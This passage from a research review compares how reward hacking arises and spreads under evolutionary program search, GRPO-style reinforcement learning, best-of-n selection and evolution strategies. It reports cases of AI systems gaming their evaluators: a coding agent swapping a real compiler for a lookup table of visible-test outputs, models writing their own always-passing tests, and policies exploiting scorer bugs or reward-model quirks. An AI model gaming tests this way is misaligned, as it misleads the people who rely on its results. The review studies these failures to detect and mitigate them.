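### Did removing exploits help the search?

Vesper's settings should have let an exploit spread quickly. Each of its five islands holds at most five programs, and 70% of parents come from the top fifth, which is a single program. An exploit that ranked first on an island would therefore be the parent of about 70% of the new programs there. Selection uses ranks, so the size of the exploit's lead makes no difference. The best programs are also copied to neighbouring islands after every 50 new programs, so an exploit could rank first on all five islands within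 a few hundred programs.

The paper says that detection improved the stronger model's results, but its table does not support this. Without detection, the best valid score was higher in three of the four comparisons and the same in the fourth. With only two runs per setting, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

Detection also uses part of the token budget, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer programs. The paper attributes the weaker model's lower scores with detection on to the same token use, but that model produced only 3% to 8% fewer programs, so this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

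Exploits may have done little damage because the search succeeded early. The stronger model matched the best human result after using about a tenth of its budget, and only tiny improvements remained. Agents may also have turned some exploits back into legitimate programs. A harder problem, on which legitimate programs improve throughout the run, would better test whether exploits disrupt the search.

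Detecting exploits could still matter when someone chooses the final program. In circle packing, a simple limit removes the absurd scores. Without it, the highest-scoring program from the stronger model's unfiltered runs would have been an exploit.

### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or a compiler. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used several features together, as the written specification required. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

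For each task, the researchers had a reference program that passed every test in both sets, so an honest program can reach the top visible score. A program that memorises the visible tests can also reach it, which makes the perfect-optimiser test inconclusive here.

In one run, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

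The researchers compared three ways of choosing which program to develop:

- Tree search extends the most promising program so far and can branch in several directions.
- Linear search always continues from the latest program and returns the last one.
- Best-so-far search also follows a single line but keeps the program with the highest visible score.

Elitism, or keeping the best-scoring program, had no consistent effect on the gap. If it encouraged exploits, best-so-far search should have a larger gap than linear search. Best-so-far search had the largest gap of the three methods with Codex, but with OpenCode, tree search had the largest gap and passed the fewest hidden tests. With Claude Code, all three gaps were between about 43 and 48 percentage points.

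Searching for longer did not reliably close the gap either. In earlier experiments on GPU code, the proportion of tasks with a visible improvement but no real one rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. Convergence on exploits could explain this rise, but so could selecting from a larger number of programs, as in best-of-n selection.

When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap narrowed on some tasks. It fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that richer tests help agents that can do the work but lack the right signal, and can backfire when the work is too difficult.

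### Do stronger models exploit more?

SpecBench and Vesper seem to give conflicting results on how a model's strength affects reward hacking. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, even though nearly all models passed almost all the visible tests. In Vesper, only the stronger model produced programs that the detector flagged.

The two studies measure different things. Most failures in SpecBench were not deliberate exploits. For instance, agents often wrote separate code for each database command, and the pieces failed when a query combined them. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Weaker models wrote more programs of this kind, which widens the gap between their visible and hidden test scores even if they never try to cheat.

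That database program is probably still far better than the unfinished code the agent started with, so it is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the starting code is the base policy. Replacing the genuine compiler with the lookup table is a clearer case of reward hacking, because the hidden score fell from 43% to zero.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also appear without any search against the visible tests. A model wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its own tests had never checked.

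A stronger model may therefore be better both at doing the task properly and at exploiting the evaluator. Which effect dominates probably depends on how hard the task is and how hard the evaluator is to exploit. Vesper's result comes from only two models and one task.

### A broad exploit in cache eviction

Poudel and colleagues evolved rules for saving memory in language models. While a model processes a long text, it stores data about each token in a cache, and a rule called an eviction policy decides which entries to discard. The researchers asked for policies that discarded 83% of the entries and scored each one by how well the model then answered questions about the text. With the full cache, the model scored 95.7.

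Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6, even in a test that required them to discard 88% of the entries, but both policies were keeping every entry. The original code sorted the entries from least to most important and kept only the last part. A mutation had deleted the five characters that selected that part. After the researchers restored those characters, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0.

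This exploit was easy to reach and appears to be broad. Once a policy keeps every entry, their ranking no longer matters, so almost any working change to the ranking formula leaves the score at 95.6. A change to an honest policy's formula can lower its score. Mutation would therefore favour the exploit for its robustness as well as its score, which is the opposite of what happens in the two-peak example.

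The evaluator did not check how many cache entries a policy kept, so a perfect optimiser would probably have kept them all too, since discarding most of them is unlikely to improve the answers. In a longer run with 12 islands, the search found a legitimate policy that scored 90.7 at step 1,073, but by step 1,264 an exploit of the same kind had replaced it as the best program. The starting program marked some code as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce this, so the mutation was able to change it.

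The project also had trouble with convergence. The best known policy combines three measures of importance that the original starting program did not use. The researchers tried more islands and different sampling temperatures in four runs totaling 2,000 steps, but none of the resulting programs used any of the three measures. They then rewrote the starting program to include the three measures in the part that the model could edit. One 500-step run from this program found a policy that used one of the measures and scored 90.1.

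Two of the four runs that failed to find the new measures also produced the exploit, but the two problems had different fixes. Checking the number of entries ruled out the exploit, and changing the starting program helped the search find better policies. Adding islands fixed neither problem. MadEvolve's developers also needed separate fixes for exploits and convergence.

### Gains that disappear on new tasks

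A search can also fit its test tasks too closely without an obvious exploit. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses (the prompts, tools and control code around a model) for coding agents. They ran the evolution on 30 programming tasks, then compared how often the resulting agents wrote secure code on those tasks and on 30 others with unfamiliar types of flaw.

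One earlier method raised security by 20 percentage points on the tasks used for evolution, but did not raise it on unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues' method raised it by 36.6 points on the tasks used for evolution and 20 points on unfamiliar ones. Their method separates general improvements from those that suit a particular set of tasks, and keeps several harnesses that each balance security and working code differently. Because it changes several things at once, the comparison does not show that variety among the harnesses caused the better result. Each task is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little.

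The researchers also found that differences in harnesses' code barely predicted differences in their performance. A population of harnesses could therefore have varied code while its members behaved alike, as NEAT's varied networks did in the gridworlds.

### What AlphaEvolve users do about exploits

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were common, although the study does not give a rate. One program changed what "length" meant by creating a new type of list. A program can therefore get a false score without editing the evaluation function, if the function uses the objects the program returns without checking them.

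Before each run, an AI critic checked the experiment for known weaknesses. It caught many common ones, but others emerged during the search. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating." Users typically ran a short experiment, checked the results, fixed the scoring and started again.

Helping a stuck search can make new exploits possible. One user wanted to slice a set of edges with as few flat cuts as possible, but the search made little progress because almost every attempt got the same score. The user asked about partial credit, perhaps for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% was a very different problem from slicing all of them. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for missed edges, so that the search could try partial solutions while still favouring complete ones.

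Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that a search may raise one part of a combined score and ignore the rest, or break a rule because the gain in score exceeds the penalty. It recommends adjusting the weights and penalties, hiding the scoring code from the model, and running each program twice to check that the output is the same. It also suggests treating programs that finish in microseconds as suspicious, since they may contain a stored answer, and testing the winning programs on new data. All of these measures change or check the score, and none involves making the population more diverse.

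## Does the same account fit policies trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning usually trains a single policy, with no crossover and no elites. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, and samples new ones.

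The policy's closest equivalent of a population is its probability distribution over responses. A response with a probability of 1% corresponds to one string in 100, and selection changes probabilities instead of numbers of copies. But changing the weights to favour one response also changes the probabilities of many others, including responses to other prompts, and a genetic algorithm has no equivalent of this.

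### Repeated selection and the divergence penalty

Suppose that each round of selection multiplies every response's probability by e^(ar), where r is its reward and a sets the strength of selection, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is proportional selection in an unlimited population, with e^(ar) as the score. If p₀ is the starting distribution, then after T rounds

p is proportional to p₀ × e^(aTr).

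Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − b × (sum of p ln(p/p₀)),

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy has not changed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so r − b ln(p/p₀) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

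p is proportional to p₀ × e^(r/b).

The two distributions are identical when b = 1/(aT), so weakening the penalty has the same effect as adding rounds of selection.

In an invented example, a policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The three have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and true values of 1, 2 and 0. The table uses a = 1. Its last column gives the entropy, −(sum of p ln p), which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly.

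| Rounds | Equivalent penalty b | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average true value | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8.2% | 18.1% | 73.7% | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

A penalty of b = 1 keeps the exploit's probability below 2%, but it also limits the probability of the good answer. The exploit becomes more likely than the ordinary answer once b falls below about 0.44. If a bug gave the exploit a reward of 20, its probability would be more than 99.99% even at b = 1.

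*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in training on coding tasks. Without regularisation, the model wrote a wrong solution and its own always-passing test function in up to 49.8% of responses. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

### Over-optimisation without training

Best-of-n selection can over-optimise a reward even though it never changes the model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on preference labels from the gold model, selected responses by proxy score, and checked the gold scores of those responses.

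As the number of responses, n, grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measure the strength of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, measured from its starting level, follows

d(A − Bd),

where A and B are constants that depend on the proxy model. It therefore peaks at d = A/(2B) and is back at its starting level at d = A/B. They chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

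Over-optimisation can therefore occur without training or a converging population. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and model, and found that the result of best-of-n selection depends critically on the extremes of the reward scores.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, following the formula d(A − B log d). Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, but its gold score peaked higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

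Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it acted like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. The equivalence between b and T would suggest this result, though they warn that it may be sensitive to their training settings.

### What policy gradients change

Ordinary policy-gradient training does not follow the multiplication rule exactly. Evolutionary game theorists call the continuous version of that rule "replicator dynamics", in which a response's share grows at a rate equal to its advantage. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the standard update includes an extra factor. It changes a response's logit, the number from which the model calculates its probability, in proportion to

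probability × advantage.

Rare responses therefore gain probability slowly. At the start of the example, the exploit's advantage is more than three times the good answer's, but the good answer's logit rises about 31 times as fast. Only 1.6% of 16-sample groups would also contain the exploit. The policy could settle on the good answer before sampling the exploit often enough to learn from it, and premature convergence would then prevent reward hacking.

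The extra factor also favours whichever response is already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that if two responses tie for the highest reward while worse ones remain, the more common one pulls further ahead. The paper argues that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, though in its equation this effect weakens as the worse responses disappear. In a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, despite an entropy bonus.

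By contrast, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, e^(r/b). A real model may be unable to represent that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty can then push training towards a policy that gives very few distinct answers, even though the optimum would keep many.

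In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which training visibly selects between existing behaviours. They taught a small language model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with roughly equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse.

They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The probability of Alice rose to almost 1, and accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label. The reward was correct for every answer it was applied to, but it gave no information about B. Since the researchers built the two behaviours into the model, the experiment shows that training can work by selection, not that it usually does.

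### Entropy collapse

For language models, researchers usually calculate entropy over the possible next tokens and average it across the text. A large fall during training is called entropy collapse. Some fall is unavoidable if training only maximises reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. This holds even if exploration is perfect and the reward is exactly right, so collapse alone is not evidence of premature convergence or a faulty reward.

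*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studied 11 open models trained without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The paper relates validation performance R to entropy H by

R = c − k e^H,

where c and k are constants fitted to the data. Performance would reach its ceiling, c − k, when entropy reached zero. The paper concludes that models trade entropy for performance. R measures success on held-out problems, so the formula describes genuine improvement and says nothing directly about reward hacking.

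The trade does not seem necessary. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a mathematics model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy had collapsed. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test.

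Later results are just as mixed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems. Another method was designed to preserve entropy, but its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps late in training.

Entropy can also change when there is nothing to exploit. Many training methods clip their updates, limiting how much one update can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that these limits affected entropy even when the rewards were random.

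*Long-MDR* (2026) distinguishes "premature entropy collapse" from ordinary convergence by checking for a sustained fall in entropy and a plateau in reward. If both occur, the program goes back to an earlier version of the model and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus. Like PACEvolve's rule, this test would miss a policy that kept getting better at an exploit.

### Patterns that spread to most responses

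Reward hacking can itself make a policy's responses more alike. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models fitted to human preferences to train models for clinical counselling and creative writing. As training continued, reward scores kept rising, but scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell.

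The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The loss of variety is part of the damage here, since one reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm. The reward model scored replies one at a time, so its scores could not reflect how often the same opening appeared.

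Some of these patterns may have hitchhiked, meaning they spread because they appeared in high-scoring responses, not because they raised the score. The share of the story-writing model's reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model did not score the reasoning. Scoring the same stories with and without "galactic" would show whether the reward model favoured the word itself.

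The researchers' method, Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a second language model examines 32 responses and their scores, and may write a penalty for an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favour. A third model checks every new response against the active penalties and subtracts 0.5 for each one that applies. The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

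| Training | Counselling benchmark, peak | Counselling benchmark, final | Writing benchmark, peak | Writing benchmark, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

"Okay" spread just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty for it took effect. Dynalize can therefore penalize a pattern only after it has appeared in several responses.

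The researchers also retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 pairs of responses that illustrated the patterns. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%). A policy trained on it exploited it in mostly different ways.

### Does narrowing come before exploitation?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three causes of reward hacking: the loss of information when a reward simplifies human goals, the pressure of optimisation, and the way policies and evaluators adapt to each other. The paper does not list loss of variety as a cause.

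In the three-response example, the policy starts exploiting before it narrows. Entropy triples while the exploit grows from 0.1% to about 20%, and falls only as the exploit becomes dominant. A developer watching for falling entropy would notice the problem only after the true value had begun to drop. A policy that starts with nearly all its probability on one ordinary answer would have to become more varied before it could switch to an exploit.

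Early narrowing may even delay exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias in the reward. It began later when the biased feature had little to do with performing the task well, because the policy had to explore more to find it. *SimHack* (2026) adds that a policy that rarely hacks at first may still discover an exploit and quickly amplify it. The same starting policy could begin hacking at very different times under different training settings.

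Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest that over-optimisation doesn't require falling entropy. When they made more updates from each batch of responses, the training reward rose, but average accuracy on held-out mathematics problems improved by less than 1%. This happened whether the settings lowered or raised entropy. However, the gap between reward and accuracy could be ordinary overfitting, and they did not test for exploits.

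No published study seems to have varied entropy alone and measured reward hacking. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of a model on human preferences, each with a different strength of penalty for leaving its starting behaviour, then trained each version further against a learned reward. Their measure of hacking damage rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. They argue that a stronger penalty lowered entropy, which made the model's responses less varied and the reward easier to exploit.

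Their measurements give this explanation little support. The three versions had nearly equal entropy before the second stage (0.81 to 0.82), and the version with the strongest penalty gained entropy during that stage. The penalty in the second stage also differed between versions. With only three versions, damage would increase with the penalty by chance one time in six.

There is better evidence that the shape of the region matters. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a link between the flatness of the point where training settles and the accuracy of the reward model there. In their experiments, steering training towards flatter regions worked better than a KL penalty and stopped the policy from hacking a language model that graded its mathematics. Flatness means that small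 changes to the weights make little difference to the reward. A policy in a flat region could still give responses with little variety. For example, it could begin every reply with "Okay" and keep doing so after many small changes to its weights.

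## Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less than reinforcement learning?

An evolution strategy (ES) moves a model's parameters towards randomly altered copies that scored well. Because each update depends on the scores of neighbouring parameter settings, ES should be less likely to settle on an exploit that works only at one precise setting. In an experiment that rewarded a language model for short answers, ES led to less reward hacking than GRPO, but the experiment did not test whether the exploit was that narrow.

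### Averaging over a cloud of models

Write θ for the current parameters. In each iteration, the program draws N sets of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each set, it scores a copy of the model at θ + σε, where σ is the noise scale. It then subtracts the copies' average reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the z-scores Z₁ to Z_N. The update is

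new θ = θ + α(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N,

where α sets the step size.

Let F(θ) be the expected reward of the model at θ. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, point out that an update with raw rewards would on average follow the slope of

F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) over the noise ε.

The z-scores mainly change the step length, so the search moves toward higher average reward over a cloud of models. A reward peak much narrower than the cloud adds little to that average.

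An invented example with a single parameter, x, shows the effect. The honest peak is a bell curve of height 10 and width 1, centred on x = 0. An exploit adds a spike of height 6 and width 0.1 at x = 1, which brings the reward there to about 12. Averaging over noise of scale σ reduces the height of a bell curve of height h and width w to

h × w / √(w² + σ²).

| Noise scale σ | Average reward at the honest peak | Average reward at the exploit peak |
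|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 10.4 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | no longer a peak |

At σ = 0.2, the honest peak is higher than the exploit's spike, but a search that started on the spike would stay there. At σ = 0.5, the spike has merged into the slope of the honest peak, so a search from any starting point would end near x = 0.13, where the actual reward is 9.9.

Averaging has much less effect on a broad exploit. Noise of σ = 0.5 would lower a spike of width 1 by only 11%. Averaging would also fail against a bug with a large enough reward, since a narrow spike of height 1,000 would still be 196 high at the same σ.

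The effect multiplies when a peak is narrow in many directions. With σ = 0.1, a spike of width 0.1 in each of ten directions falls to 1/32 of its height, while a peak of width 1 in all ten loses about 5%. This resembles survival of the flattest, with parameter noise in place of mutation.

### Where the robustness argument comes from

The argument goes back to *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). A finite-difference method makes tiny changes to the parameters to estimate the slope at one point, whereas ES makes larger changes and raises the average reward over all of them. In the paper's experiments with a neural network of nearly 167,000 parameters, ES found solutions that stood up better to random changes in the parameters, but such solutions can still exploit the reward.

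*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) replies that the differences between ES and finite differences fade in problems with many dimensions. ES weights each random change to the model by the altered model's reward, while the finite-difference estimate weights the same change by that reward minus the unaltered model's reward. The paper proves that the gap between the two estimates shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. However, both estimates use changes of the same size and so smooth the reward in the same way, which means the proof doesn't show that ES follows the slope at a single point.

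Reinforcement learning also averages over noise, but the noise has a different source. In GRPO, the model samples a group of responses with the same weights, and the noise comes from choosing each token at random.

If σ were tiny and both methods scored randomly sampled responses, ES and an ordinary policy gradient would estimate the same slope. Any lasting difference in reward hacking would have to come from a larger σ, from errors in the estimates, or from how each method generates the responses it scores.

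### Rewarding a model for short answers

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) applied ES to all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. On Countdown, a task in which the model must write an equation that reaches a target number, ES raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 57.5% for the best reinforcement learning method.

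To compare side effects, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly. The reward depended on length and not on whether the answer was right. They trained on two questions, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other a logic puzzle about penguins, and tested on eight others. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations.

GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols when it had no KL penalty or only a weak one. A stronger penalty prevented this. ES never produced nonsense, even without a penalty. The table gives averages and standard deviations for the settings with the highest rewards.

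| Method | KL penalty | Noise scale σ | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | – | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | – | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | – | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | – | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES | none | 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
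| ES | none | 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

ES matched GRPO's reward while staying closer to the starting model, and its results varied much less between runs. But the averages exclude the models that produced nonsense, so they don't show how much reward the exploit earned, and the first two rows each average fewer than four runs.

A reward based only on length gives the same score to a correct one-word answer and a meaningless string of the same length. A perfect optimiser could return either, so ES gave up little or no reward by avoiding meaningless strings. The experiment shows which of two equally rewarded options each method tended to reach, but not whether ES would pass up an exploit that earned more reward. In Qbert, ES used such an exploit.

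### Did averaging prevent the nonsense?

Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is less prone to reward hacking because a hacked solution usually lacks good solutions around it. They did not measure this for the nonsense answers, and they say there is still no direct evidence for their broader account, in which noise smooths a jagged reward landscape. A simple check would be to add increasing amounts of noise to a model that gives nonsense and to one that gives short correct answers, then compare how quickly their rewards fall.

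Nonsense answers may not be more fragile than correct ones when the weights change. Many symbols are equally short, so a change that swaps one for another leaves the length reward the same. A correct answer needs a particular word, but replacing that word with an equally short one would not change the length reward either.

More generally, the reward function does not encode the designer's distinction between exploits and intended behaviour, so an exploit is not necessarily sensitive to small changes in the weights.

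Qiu and colleagues also offer an explanation based on how each method explores. GRPO samples every token at random, so it can produce a nonsense symbol that the model rarely uses. If the model began its answer with such a symbol once in 1,000 tries, about 3% of groups of 30 responses would contain one, and a high reward would make it more common. In their ES runs, each altered model always chose its most likely token, so a nonsense symbol could appear only if the noise made it the most likely choice. ES may therefore have avoided reward hacking because it seldom encountered the exploit, regardless of the exploit's width.

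ES would move towards an exploit if one altered model found it. If one of 30 altered models finds an exploit and the other 29 tie, that model's reward has a z-score of √29, or about 5.4, whether the exploit scores 100 or 1,000,000. With the step size at half the noise scale, as in the conciseness runs, the parameters then move about 9% of the way to that model. The next set of altered models is more likely to contain the exploit if it depends on only a few directions in the weights, but will almost certainly miss it if it needs precise values in thousands of directions.

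Starting ES and GRPO from a model that already cheats would help separate the two explanations. If averaging matters, ES should move away from a narrow exploit even when the model uses it often. If only exploration matters, ES should keep the exploit, as GRPO does.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that already cheated, with hacks making up 56.2% of the responses that the automatic checker accepted. After training on only 320 responses, that share had risen to 97.8%, and correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2% of all responses. Hacking rose and correct answers fell in all five repetitions. No published study seems to have run ES from a similar starting point for comparison.

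Wahi's small exact model suggests why the starting point could matter. It compares flexible optimisation with a search confined to a limited family of output distributions, both starting from a true reward of about 0.31. When the proxy overrated rare outputs, the confined search finished with a true reward of 0.60, while the flexible one rose to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the confined search fell to 0.04. The model does not include ES, but it shows that a restriction can protect against proxy errors far from the starting point and still amplify one close to it.

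No one appears to have repeated the conciseness comparison on another reward with a known exploit. In a later conference poster, Qiu and colleagues repeat the claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, but conciseness is still the only task they offer as evidence.

### How ES moves a large model

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that partway through training on Sudoku and Countdown, all 30 altered copies in an iteration would score worse than the model at the centre, yet the central model kept improving. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if averaging keeps ES away from narrow peaks, because the models it trains should then cope well with noise of the size used in training.

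They saved models from these runs and tested each with 300 random parameter changes at several noise scales. Noise hardly affected the untrained model's average reward. By iteration 100 it consistently lowered the reward, and by iteration 500 the Sudoku model's altered copies scored several standard deviations below the unaltered model at the noise scale used in training. ES had moved to a region of parameter space where the reward was more sensitive to noise, although noise cannot lower the reward much when a model solves few puzzles.

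The search could still improve because random changes in billions of dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they lower every copy's reward by a similar amount. The z-scores remove this shared loss, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. When Dailey and colleagues reduced the noise until some copies did score higher than the centre, training made much less progress.

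This doesn't refute the averaging argument, since the average over the cloud may have been rising as well, but it does limit what averaging can do. If noise reduces the reward of every nearby model by the same amount, averaging lowers the whole landscape evenly and doesn't push the search toward flatter regions. Averaging steers ES away from an exploit only if noise reduces reward more there than at the alternatives within reach.

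Most of the distance that ES travels also has nothing to do with the reward. In the simplest version of Dailey and colleagues' analysis, each update moves a distance α along the slope and

α√((d − 1)/N)

sideways, where d is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured how far evolution strategies moved a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four tasks in turn. If the sideways steps are a random walk, the total distance after T iterations should be about α√(dT/N). With their settings, that is about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy with distances of 1.0 and 1.8.

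ES has been described as crossing a broad plateau, and GRPO as following a narrow, steep direction. However, the flatness along the ES path may come mostly from the random part of the movement. On tasks outside the training set, moving along the ES direction had much the same effect on the model as moving in a random direction. Models partway between the ES and GRPO solutions also performed well, so the two methods had not settled on separate peaks.

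The low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment did not fully carry over to other tasks either. After the first task, the divergence on that task was 0.21 with ES and 0.38 with GRPO. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the "KL advantage of ES is not universal".

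ES seems to preserve more variety in a model's answers. Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal computation and measured how often at least one of several responses was correct. After training on school mathematics, GRPO did worse than the untrained model with both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES did better than the untrained model on average with both numbers of attempts, and it avoided the entropy collapse seen with GRPO. GRPO improved more than ES when the model had only one attempt. *Beyond the Best Guess* also found that ES preserved a wider range of correct solutions.

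These results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the studies counted correct answers and did not test the methods on a faulty reward. A model that keeps uncommon correct answers might still occasionally give an honest response after learning an exploit.

### Penalising steepness directly

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether flat regions are exploited less without using ES at all. They kept ordinary reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the objective:

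average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where the gradient is the slope of the average proxy reward with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply it, the program calculates the gradient at the current weights and again a small step uphill, then uses the difference between the two.

They assume that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses. If the proxy scores two nearly identical responses very differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a flat peak produces few such pairs, so the proxy should be more accurate there. The proof covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and extending it to text requires some measure of how similar two responses are.

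The clearest test used school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a small language model that was given the correct answer judged each response. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models answered correctly.

| Training | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model | Answer check, 0.5B model | Answer check, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
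| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
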